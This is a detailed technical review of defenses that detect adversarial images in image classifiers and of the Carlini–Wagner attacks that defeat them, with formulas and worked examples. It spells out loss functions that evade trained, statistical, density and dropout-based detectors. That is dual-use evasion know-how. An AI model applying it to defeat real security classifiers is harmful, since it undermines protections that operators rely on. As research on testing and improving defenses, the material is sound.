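A false positive rate of 28% would make the detector nearly useless for deciding which images a person should check. If one image in 100 were adversarial, then out of 10,000 images the detector would flag 81 of the 100 adversarial ones and 2,772 of the 9,900 natural ones, so only about one alarm in 35 would be real.

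False alarms are still a problem for detectors of this kind. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of machine learning in particle physics, a detector trained on simulated events accepted only about 80% of real, unaltered collision events at strict settings and misclassified the rest as adversarial.

### Turning two networks into one classifier

An attacker with perfect knowledge needs an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner could use their attack unchanged against Grosse and colleagues' defense, because the defended network is a single classifier with an extra outlier class that has a logit like any other. If the network classifies an image as the attacker's chosen digit, that digit's logit is higher than the outlier class's, so the image also passes the detector.

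The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network. The defended network had learned to recognize adversarial examples made for the undefended network, but the attack found new ones that were almost as close to the original images.

Gong and colleagues' classifier and detector are separate networks, so Carlini and Wagner joined them in a function G that behaves like Grosse and colleagues' network. If the classifier has N classes, G has N + 1 scores. The first N are the classifier's logits, and the last is

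G(x) for class N + 1 = (D(x) + 1) · (highest logit of the classifier)

where D(x) is the detector's raw score, positive for images it considers adversarial and negative for those it accepts.

Take a classifier with two classes and logits of 2 and 5. If the detector's score D(x) is +0.4, the third score is 1.4 · 5 = 7, the highest of the three, so G assigns the image to the adversarial class. If D(x) is −0.4, the third score is 0.6 · 5 = 3, and G gives the image the same label as the classifier, class 2. In general, G chooses the adversarial class when D(x) is positive, because the highest logit is then multiplied by more than 1, and keeps the classifier's label when D(x) is negative.

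This works only if the highest logit is positive. With logits of −2 and −5 and a detector score of +0.4, the third score would be −2.8, so G would accept an image that the detector flags. The attacker can avoid this by adding a constant to all the logits, which doesn't change the classifier's probabilities.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked G as if it were an ordinary network. Suppose the target is class 1 and the search starts from logits of 2 and 5 with a detector score of +0.4. G's third score is 7, the highest competing score, so the loss is 7 − 2 = 5, and the search tries to lower the detector's score as well as raise the target's logit. Once the detector's score drops below zero, class 2 is the strongest competitor, and the search concentrates on the classifier. It may switch back and forth several times. At logits of 4.1 and 4 with a detector score of −0.1, the third score is 3.69,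 so the target leads both competitors and the loss is zero.

The confidence parameter also applies to the detector. If κ = 2 and the target's logit is 5, the adversarial class can score at most 3, so the detector's score must be −0.4 or lower. An attacker can use this margin against a defender who flags images at a threshold below zero.

### Why G is nearly linear

Many other functions would give the same labels as G. The simplest would set the last score very high when the detector flags the image and very low otherwise. But that score would jump at the threshold and be flat everywhere else, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

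Using the detector's probability instead of its raw score would provide a slope, but often a tiny one. The detector converts its score to a probability with an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. At a score of 20, the slope is about two billionths, so the search would barely move until the image was close to passing. The three losses built on plain probabilities failed in the 2016 comparison for the same reason.

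Carlini and Wagner therefore designed G to be "mostly linear". When the highest logit is 5, lowering the detector's score by 0.1 lowers G's last score by 0.5, whether the detector's score is 20 or 0.2. The slope changes with the highest logit, but not by several orders of magnitude, so binary search can still find a suitable c.

With G, the attack defeated Gong and colleagues' detector every time on MNIST, at a mean distortion of 2.31. Carlini and Wagner put the increase in distortion at about 10%, much the same as for Grosse and colleagues' defense, and observe that the two defenses are very similar. For CIFAR-10, the reported increase differs between versions of their paper. One version gives 24% for Gong and colleagues' defense and 8% for Grosse and colleagues', while another gives less than 5% for both. All of these increases are small in absolute terms, because adversarial examples on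 CIFAR-10 are so close to the originals to begin with.

The same function defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, the largest relative increase of the three reported with the main results. But a distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about one brightness step, which nobody could see. The detector in this test had learned from attacks that targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner report no test of the version that Metzen and colleagues had trained against a dynamic adversary, so it is unknown how much that training would have raised the distortion.

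### Splitting the training set

For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner gave half of the training images to the attacker and the other half to the defender. Each trained a model with the same design and defense. The attacker then made high-confidence adversarial examples on his own model and tried them on the defender's.

Transfer usually requires more distortion than a direct attack, even without a defense, so Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between undefended networks. On MNIST, 98% of the examples transferred, at a mean distortion of 5.1. With Grosse and colleagues' defense on both networks, 98% still transferred, at a mean distortion of 5.3. The defense therefore increased the distortion by only 4%. Nearly all of the difference between 5.3 and the 2.05 of a direct attack on an undefended network comes from the attacker's lack of access, so comparing those two figures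 would have made the defense look much more effective than it was. The results for Gong and colleagues' detector were the same.

Papernot and McDaniel had noticed that distortions above 5 can start to alter the digits themselves. The MNIST test is therefore good evidence that the extra class adds almost nothing, but weaker evidence that an attacker could fool the network without knowing its parameters, using changes people would overlook.

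The corresponding test of Metzen and colleagues' detector doesn't have this weakness. The attacker had the classifier and lacked only the detector. Even low-confidence examples made with one detector got past the other 84% of the time. High-confidence examples got past it 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion, and still looked the same as the originals. In one version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner attribute this result to MNIST. That must be a mistake, because the defense was designed for CIFAR-10, and in another version they drop the label and state that they did not evaluate the defense on MNIST.

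### Combining detectors

Several detectors together might succeed where each one fails if each detects some images that another misses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), a group that included Carlini, tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They combined Gong and colleagues' detector, Metzen and colleagues' detector and a third with a different design, none of which had been intended for use with the others. The attacker knew all of the detectors' parameters and had to evade all three with the same image.

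Fooling the combined detectors took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. He and colleagues also found that adversarial examples designed to evade one defense often evaded others. This may explain the small gain, since combining detectors helps only if they miss different images.

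## Detectors based on the statistics of images and of network layers

A detector trained on adversarial examples can miss an attack that changes images in ways its training set doesn't include. Five of the ten defenses that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 were based instead on a hypothesis about how adversarial images differ from natural ones. Some looked for the difference in the pixels, and others in the values the classifier computes from them.

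### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes images by how their pixels vary together. It finds the direction along which the images in a dataset differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on until there are as many directions, or components, as pixels. Each image has one coefficient per component, which measures how far the image lies from the average in that direction. Suppose images have only two pixels, which are almost always equally bright. The first component brightens both pixels together and accounts for nearly all the variation. The second brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and its coefficient is close to zero for every natural image. If an attacker brightens only one pixel by 0.1, the second coefficient changes by 0.07, which is small but enough to take the image outside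 the range of natural ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for such traces in the late components, which account for little of the variation in natural images. They first whitened the coefficients, dividing each by its standard deviation over the training images to put all the components on the same scale. If a component's coefficient is typically 0.001 in natural images, whitening turns a coefficient of 0.07 into 70. The detector's score is the variance of an image's whitened coefficients from the 700th onwards on MNIST, and from the 2,500th onwards on CIFAR-10.

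They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 100% for FGSM images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For images from an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Every FGSM image on MNIST scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural digits.

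Hendrycks and Gimpel also attacked their own detector. They added two terms to the attacker's loss:

−log(μ + σ − v) and −log(v − μ + σ)

Here v is the image's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of natural images' scores. Each term grows without limit as v approaches one edge of the band from μ − σ to μ + σ, which should keep the search inside the band. The search found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

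### The blank borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the detector works on MNIST when the attacker ignores it. They found the closest adversarial example to each test image and calculated the average size of each coefficient. Natural and adversarial digits had similar early coefficients but very different late ones.

The difference arose because MNIST's designers centered each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last components describe changes in these border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack isn't constrained to keep the border black, so it leaves slightly positive values there.

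Of the 85 coefficients that the MNIST detector uses, 74 belong to these nearly empty components. Whitening divides them by standard deviations that are almost zero, so even a faint change at the border produces an enormous score. This probably explains the 10 billion standard deviations. It may also explain why the adaptive attack found nothing on MNIST, since one step that alters a border pixel can push the score far outside the band, where the logarithms are undefined. Carlini and Wagner suggest leaving the border pixels unchanged as a simpler way to avoid detection.

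Photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the detector works only on MNIST, which conflicts with the AUC of 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for CIFAR-10. The two tests used different attacks. In a related experiment with the same attack settings, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative images had a mean L2 distortion of 0.43, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The tests also measured different quantities, since Carlini and Wagner describe comparing average coefficients, while the detector uses whitened variance. Their result is good evidence that the large gap on MNIST is an artifact, but it doesn't directly measure the detector's error rates on CIFAR-10.

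Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that future attacks might bypass all of their detectors, and that attackers could already bypass the one that flags images when the classifier's probabilities look unusual. But when they forced the probabilities on adversarial CIFAR-10 images to look typical, the mean L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, depending on how typical the probabilities had to be, and up to 37% of attempts failed. They hoped that a combination of detectors would force attackers to make conspicuous changes. He and colleagues later tested this idea on other detectors and found little benefit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that attackers have since circumvented Hendrycks and Gimpel's methods.

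### Training on fewer components

If adversarial examples depend on the late components, a defender could discard those components before classifying the image. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first k components of each image, so that attackers would have to change an image more to fool it. Carlini and Wagner include this method among their ten detectors, although it doesn't flag adversarial examples.

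Bhagoji and colleagues explain the idea with a linear classifier, which multiplies each coefficient by a weight and adds up the results. If one coefficient typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, the second needs a weight 100 times larger to influence the label as much as the first. An attacker can then move the output as much by changing the second coefficient by 0.1 as by changing the first by 10. Discarding the second component removes some information the classifier could use, but it hinders the attacker much more.

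The method worked well for linear classifiers. Using 80 components raised the L2 change needed to fool the classifier on half of the MNIST test images from 0.16 to 0.95 and lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6%. The gain was smaller for a neural network. Against an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, using 40 components raised the distortion needed to fool the network on 90% of the images from 1.5 to 2.16. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, which few of the other teams did.

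Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the same network with between 9 and 784 components and ran targeted attacks on each. The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the version with all 784. Its accuracy was about 97%. This agrees with Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that the method makes such a network more robust.

However, the network was a weak starting point because it was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before. Image classifiers are usually convolutional and apply small filters to groups of neighboring pixels. A list of PCA coefficients has no neighboring pixels, so a convolutional network can't use it. Carlini and Wagner found that almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defense was harder to attack than the 25-component network and more accurate, at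 99.5%. A defender would therefore gain more by switching to a convolutional network than by discarding components.

They then tested the defense on a convolutional network, using a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. This variant reduces each image to its first k components and converts the result back into pixels, which a convolutional network can classify. Accuracy reached 99% with at least 25 components, but the network was no more robust than one that received the original images.

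This attack also defeats Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. A network that ignores the late components has no gradient along them, so the attack changes only the early ones. The detector missed Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples because their late coefficients were the same as in the original images.

Bhagoji and colleagues revised their paper in November 2017. The revision reports a limitation similar to the one found in the study of ten detectors, though it doesn't mention that study. On a convolutional network, the defense offered "only marginal security improvement", which they attribute to the loss of local information.

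### Statistics of the inner layers

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied PCA to values inside the network. They began with a late layer of an ImageNet classifier and 4,000 adversarial images made with L-BFGS. Compared with natural images, the adversarial ones varied less in the first 500 to 700 components and more in the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some coefficients were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

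A detector based on these late components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it. The late components hardly affect the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces and still fool the classifier. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

Li and Li turned to the convolutional layers, where each filter produces a value at every position in the image. They summarized each filter's values by their minimum, maximum and percentiles, along with statistics from PCA. A linear classifier at each layer uses these numbers to judge whether the image is natural, and the classifiers work in sequence as a cascade:

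1. The classifier at the first layer judges the image.
2. If it considers the image natural, the cascade accepts the image immediately.
3. If not, the classifier at the next layer judges it.
4. The cascade reports the image as adversarial only if every classifier flags it.

The cascade's false positive rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If three stages each flag 30% of the natural images that reach them, the cascade flags 2.7%. The true positive rate shrinks in the same way, so each stage has to catch nearly all the adversarial images that reach it. Li and Li set each stage to catch 97% on the AlexNet network and 98% on VGG-16, a deeper network. Five stages at 97% would catch about 86% of adversarial images. Against L-BFGS, the cascade's overall accuracy was 83.4% on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16.

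Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on images from their own attack and tested it on more images from the same attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images and flagged 37% of natural ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and flagged 40%. They report that the complete cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

The last two figures are hard to interpret. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it, whereas Li and Li's rejects an image only if every stage flags it. Under Li and Li's rule, later stages can only reduce the false positive rate, so it couldn't rise from 37% at the first stage to 92% for the whole cascade. Carlini and Wagner may have built the cascade with the rule reversed. They may also have set each stage to catch nearly all adversarial images, as Li and Li did, which would raise the false positive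 rate at every stage. They don't report how many adversarial images the whole cascade caught.

The first-stage results are easier to interpret and only slightly better than guessing. But early layers also gave weak results in Li and Li's own tests on AlexNet, where accuracy rose from 57.5% at the earliest layer they list to 79% at the last. Carlini and Wagner didn't test the detector on ImageNet, for which Li and Li had designed it. Li and Li added an ImageNet test in an October 2017 revision, which doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's results. They used DeepFool, an attack that also searches for small changes, and reported an AUC above 90%. The detector may work better on large photographs than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests suggest, at least when the attacker isn't trying to evade it.

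Li and Li expected their detector to resist informed attackers too, because they believed that an attacker couldn't compute gradients through its statistics. This is doubtful, because the maximum and the percentiles of a filter's values are themselves among those values, so each has a usable gradient almost everywhere. The attacker also needs only one stage of the cascade to accept the image, so an attack on the first linear classifier alone might be enough. Neither paper reports trying one.

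### Comparing whole batches

Before adding an outlier class to the classifier, Grosse and colleagues studied an easier problem. They asked whether a statistical test could tell if a set of images was all natural or all adversarial by comparing it with a set known to be natural. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions from which two sets were drawn.

In theory, the MMD considers every function in some large family, averages it over each set, and takes the biggest difference between the two averages. The usual way to compute it relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar two images are. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

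k(x, y) = e^(−|x − y|² / σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the L2 distance grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The squared MMD is then approximately

(average similarity within set A) + (average within set B) − 2 · (average between A and B)

If all three averages are 0.30, the result is 0. If the similarity between the sets is only 0.25, the result is 0.10.

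Even two random samples from the same source differ slightly, so the test compares the measured MMD with the values that chance alone produces. It pools the two sets, splits the images at random into two new sets and computes the MMD again, repeating this many times. If the original MMD is larger than at least 95% of these values, the test classifies the original sets as coming from different distributions.

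Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles and counted an attack as reliably detected if the test succeeded in all 200 trials. On MNIST, this took 50 images for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. Even 500 images weren't enough for an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image. The MMD was 0.105 between unaltered training and test images, and it rose to 0.603 for FGSM at ε = 0.275 but only to 0.14 for JSMA. Mirroring the digits, which is not an attack, raised it to 0.306. The test therefore responds much more strongly to changes across the whole image than to changes in a few pixels.

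They argued that, in theory, no attacker could mislead such a test, because a large enough sample would reveal the difference in distribution. They acknowledged that "large enough" might mean an infinite number of images, and that an attacker could hide a few adversarial images among many natural ones. They described the test as a tool for studying adversarial examples, not a defense.

Carlini and Wagner applied the test to images from their own attack and found no significant difference with 100 images on MNIST or with the entire CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. The MNIST result alone is weak evidence, since detecting JSMA had already required 100 images and a larger set might have revealed the new attack too. The CIFAR-10 result is much stronger, because few defenders could expect to collect 10,000 adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial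 examples "without significant modification".

Gao, Liu and colleagues later made such a modification in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and traced it to how earlier researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels treats all differences alike, and two ordinary photographs differ far more than an adversarial change alters an image. Those researchers also hadn't tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Gao and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from a trained classifier and tuned the kernel to separate the two sets. Their version detected adversarial images.

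Gao and colleagues also found that the ordinary test raises too many false alarms when the images in a set depend on one another, as they may when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one original. Shuffling is valid only for independent images, so the test can find a difference even when both sets come from the same distribution. The researchers replaced the shuffling with a method that allows for dependence.

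These results support Grosse and colleagues' original claim that the two distributions differ. But Gao and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 6 to 20 of the 255 brightness steps, much more than the closest adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 require. A test on batches also can't identify which images to reject, which is why Grosse and colleagues added the outlier class.

### Density in the last hidden layer

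In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) also used the classifier's features instead of pixels, but they tested one image at a time. They assumed that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface can turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. An adversarial change alters the classifier's label without altering what the picture shows, so they expected it to push the image off the surface.

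They measured this in the last hidden layer, whose outputs the network uses to compute the logits. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs for image x, and let t be the label that the network gives it. The detector adds up the image's similarity to every training image of class t:

density(x) = sum over training images xᵢ of class t of e^(−|φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)|² / σ²)

This method is called kernel density estimation. Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign from the exponent, which would give the highest scores to the most unusual images.

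Suppose σ is 1 and the class has three training images. If they lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from x, the density is 0.78 + 0.37 + 0.02 = 1.17. If all three lie at a distance of 3, the density is 0.0004. The detector flags any image whose density is below a chosen threshold.

Feinman and colleagues recognized that this would work only if the adversarial image ended up far from the training images of its new class. For images that came close to them, they added a second measure based on randomness in the network. A detector that combined the two had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. They also counted how often an attack lowered an image's density. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

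| Attack | Mean L2 distortion | Adversarial images with lower density than the original |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 70.1% |
| Repeated FGSM, stopping once the label changes | 0.48 | 76.4% |
| Repeated FGSM, continuing well past that point | 2.14 | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 3.45 | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | 2.70 | 92.4% |

Carlini and Wagner, however, found that 80% of their adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than the originals, and so were more natural by this measure. A threshold that rejected most of the adversarial examples would also reject many natural images.

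Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes as few pixels as possible but may change each one a lot. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version to find the closest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, that example usually requires a change many times smaller than 2.70. In Feinman and colleagues' results, repeated FGSM lowered the density much less often when it stopped as soon as the label changed.

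Carlini and Wagner don't explain why the density went up. One possible reason is that the attack changes the features the detector measures. The target class's logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so raising it tends to push those outputs towards values typical of that class.

### Adding density to the attacker's loss

On MNIST, the density detector did recognize images from the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. For the perfect-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner added a term g to the objective:

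minimize |x′ − x|² + c · (f(x′) + g(x′))

g(x′) = max(−log density(x′) − m, 0)

As before, f is low when the image gets the target label. The new term g penalizes a low density. The number m is the median of −log density over the training images, so g reaches zero only when the adversarial image's density is at least as high as that of half the training images. A defender who rejected such an image for its low density would also have to reject about half of the natural images.

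The logarithm gives the search a usable slope even when the image is far from the training data. For a single training image at a distance of 5, with σ at 1, the density is about 10⁻¹¹ and its slope is about 10⁻¹⁰, too small to guide the search, but the slope of −log density is 10. Carlini and Wagner had built G to be nearly linear for the same reason.

The attack has two phases:

1. Run the ordinary attack to find an image with the target label. The detector will usually flag it.
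2. Starting from that image, minimize the full objective until the density is high enough.

Separating the phases lets the attacker use one value of c for changing the label and another for evading the detector. In the second phase, Carlini and Wagner saved time by computing the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

The attack evaded the detector, but the mean distortion on MNIST rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to see that someone has altered the digits. The detectors trained on adversarial examples had increased distortion on MNIST by only 10%. Carlini and Wagner compare the detector to a nearest-neighbor classifier that uses a network's features, and note that earlier work had found a similar type of classifier effective on MNIST. The detector was not similarly effective on CIFAR-10.

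Keeping the detector's training data secret didn't stop the attack. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training images and the attacker, who still had the classifier, the other 5%. The attacker estimated the density from that 5%, and the attack succeeded with the same distortion as before. A small sample was enough to learn which features are typical of each digit. Feinman and colleagues revised their paper in November 2017, but the revision doesn't mention the attack.

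### A density term from 2013

Attackers had used density estimates years before anyone proposed this detector. In their 2013 work on PDF files and digits, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker an objective of this form:

minimize score(x′) − λ · density(x′), with the distance from x to x′ at most d

The score is high for files that the classifier considers malicious. The density measures how close x′ lies to known harmless files, again using a kernel, and λ sets the weight of the density term. This term had helped many more PDF files escape detection when the gradient was too flat to follow.

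Biggio and colleagues added this term because a classifier's output is unreliable in regions with no training data. An attack that only lowers the score can enter such a region and stop at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. The term moves the search towards harmless files, into regions that the classifier has learned to label harmless. They called the term "mimicry", after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as ordinary traffic.

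Biggio and colleagues weren't trying to evade a density detector. Unlike the 2017 attack, theirs measures density from the input features instead of a hidden layer, limits distortion instead of minimizing it, and doesn't take the logarithm of the density. Without the logarithm, the density term has almost no effect far from harmless examples, and they warn that λ must be large enough for the term to matter alongside the classifier's score.

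They also predicted the main drawback of the 2017 attack. A search that has to imitate natural data is less direct, so it may need to change the input more to reach the same score. Carlini and Wagner cite this paper when they define their types of attacker, but don't mention its density term when they introduce their own.

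## Detectors based on randomness and blurring

Feinman and colleagues designed a second detector to catch adversarial images that the density detector misses. It changes the network at random and checks whether the network's output stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed more distortion to defeat it than to defeat any of the other nine detectors.

### Disagreement between random networks

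The randomness comes from dropout, which normally switches off random units only during training, to reduce overfitting. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards, so that each run on an image uses a slightly different network and gives slightly different probabilities. They justified this with earlier work showing that a dropout network approximates a Bayesian model, which considers many functions that fit the training data. These functions agree near the training images but can differ elsewhere, so disagreement on an input is a sign that the training data reveal little about it.

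The uncertainty score is

U(x) = (average of |F(x)|² over all runs) − |average of F(x) over all runs|²

where F(x) is the list of probabilities from one run and |F(x)|² is the sum of their squares. The result equals the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30, found that any number above 20 worked about equally well, and flagged an image if U exceeded 0.02.

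Suppose a network has two classes, and half the runs give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 while the other half give 0.85 and 0.15. Then U is 0.825 − 0.82 = 0.005, and the detector accepts the image. If half the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the others give 0.1 and 0.9, U is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and the detector flags it. The threshold is strict enough that the detector also flags an image when 29 of 30 runs are certain of one class and the last is certain of another, which gives a U of 0.064.

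An ambiguous image doesn't necessarily trigger the detector. If every run gives a badly written digit a probability of 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 7, U is zero. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) consider this an advantage over measures that respond to any prediction split between classes.

On MNIST, the detector detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and flagged fewer than 1% of natural ones. For an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, it detected 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where most of the other detectors did worse. Carlini and Wagner don't give the false positive rate for CIFAR-10. The ordinary attack may be easy to detect because it stops just past the network's decision boundary. Removing units moves the boundary, so some of the random networks still give the original label.

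An attack that goes further past the boundary should therefore be harder to detect, and Feinman and colleagues had already seen this. On CIFAR-10, repeated FGSM raised uncertainty for 83.4% of images when it stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when it continued well past that point. They relied on the density detector to catch the rest.

Smith and Gal explain that confident predictions leave little room for disagreement between runs. For the score above, this follows from the formula, because the squares of a run's probabilities never add up to more than 1. U is therefore at most 1 − p², where p is the average probability of the leading class. If p is 0.99, U is at most 0.0199, just under the threshold.

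### An attack that failed and its repair

Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined function G that had defeated the trained detectors. They gave the extra, adversarial class the score

(1 + U(x) − 0.02) · (highest logit)

which is the highest score whenever U exceeds the threshold. But the detector still caught 60% of the images that this attack produced.

They attributed the failure to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits to compute U. This makes the slope of U vary by orders of magnitude, so no single constant c suits the whole search. Suppose 29 of the 30 random networks give the target class a probability of almost 1, but in the last one the original class's logit is still 20 higher than the target's. The attack has to change that network's label to lower U. But the network gives the target a probability of about two billionths, which barely changes when the logits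 do, so the gradient of U does little to guide the search.

For the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner removed U from the objective. They chose a set of random networks, kept the missing units in each one fixed, and added up the ordinary losses:

loss(x′) = sum over networks j of max( (highest Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ among the other classes) − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ, −κ )

If the target class's logit is 4 below the highest other logit in one network, 1 below it in another, and 2 above it in a third, the loss at κ = 0 is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The search then changes the image to reduce the loss from the first two networks, which still assign it to another class. The gradients stay usable because the loss is computed from logits. An image that gets the target label from enough random networks will probably also get it from the ones the detector draws later.

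Agreement on the label is not quite enough, because the probabilities can still vary, but requiring a margin solves this. With ten classes, a lead of 7 logits over every other class gives the target a probability above 0.99, so an image with that lead in every network is certain to pass.

The repaired attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people begin to notice it. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest distortion that any of the defenses required, although their attack on the density detector needed 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the distortion was 1.1, about five times the baseline. Carlini and Wagner judged this imperceptible. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each color value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

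The second attack's success fits their explanation of why the first failed but doesn't prove it. The second attack replaced probabilities with logits and the random score with a fixed set of networks, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

### How much the randomness was worth

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken". Even an attacker who knows every parameter can't predict which units dropout will remove on the next run, so he has to fool networks he hasn't seen, much like an attacker without access to the model who relies on adversarial examples transferring from another network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer need about four times as much distortion as ordinary ones, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase.

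The limited-knowledge test on MNIST supports this account. Images made for one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. With 15% more distortion, the rate rose to 98%. Carlini and Wagner count this as a success for the defense, because an attacker with perfect knowledge did little better than one with limited knowledge. They called randomization the most promising direction for future work, especially if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring.

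Smith and Gal describe dropout uncertainty as a partial exception to the failure of the ten defenses. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) cites density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of the ten against optimization attacks with full knowledge. There is a good case for this view of dropout, which increased the distortion an attack needs fivefold, while no trained detector increased it by more than 34% on CIFAR-10. The case for density is much weaker, since that detector failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker ignored it.

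But extra distortion matters to an attacker only if people can see it, and on CIFAR-10 they could not. A better attack might also reduce the fivefold figure.

Better estimates of uncertainty might have strengthened the idea. Smith and Gal found regions far from the training data where a dropout network's uncertainty was wrongly low, and suggested combining several such networks. Later attacks make this look less promising. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) reports adversarial examples that look like the originals and fool Bayesian networks without producing unusual uncertainty. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used fairly simple attacks to make Bayesian networks mislabel inputs and to defeat detection based on their uncertainty. Even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method for sampling many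 sets of weights, were highly vulnerable.

Randomness can also help an attacker who can try again. If a detector misses a particular image on 10% of its runs, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that defenses often don't need randomness to be robust. It advises designers to avoid randomness where possible and to test a version without it.

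### Blurring the image

The last of the ten defenses replaces every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. Li and Li reasoned that an attack's positive and negative changes would mostly cancel out. If an attack brightens five of the nine pixels by 0.1 and darkens the other four by 0.1, their average changes by only 0.011.

Li and Li detected adversarial images with their cascade and used the filter only to recover the correct labels of the images it flagged. On ImageNet, they counted a classification as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. Blurring raised accuracy on adversarial images from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original images. A 5-by-5 filter raised it to only 68.0%. Li and Li called the experiment "overly simplistic" and ran it mainly to show how easily some adversarial changes can be cancelled out.

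The filter also worked against a Carlini–Wagner attack that did not account for it. Blurring corrected the labels of 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, and high-confidence examples needed three times the distortion to stay misclassified. But the filter is equivalent to a convolutional layer whose nine weights are all 1/9, so an attacker can add it to the start of the network and compute gradients through it as usual. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this longer network, the mean distortion was no higher than without the filter.

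### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) classifies both the original image and simplified, or "squeezed", versions of it, then compares the predictions. Classifying only a blurred image would give the attacker a single network to fool. Each squeezed version's score is the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between its class probabilities and the original's. The score ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete certainty about different classes. The detector flags the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold.

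Xu and colleagues chose squeezers that remove different kinds of change. Reducing color depth removes small changes to many pixels. At one bit per pixel, every value rounds to black or white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, removes large changes to a few isolated pixels.

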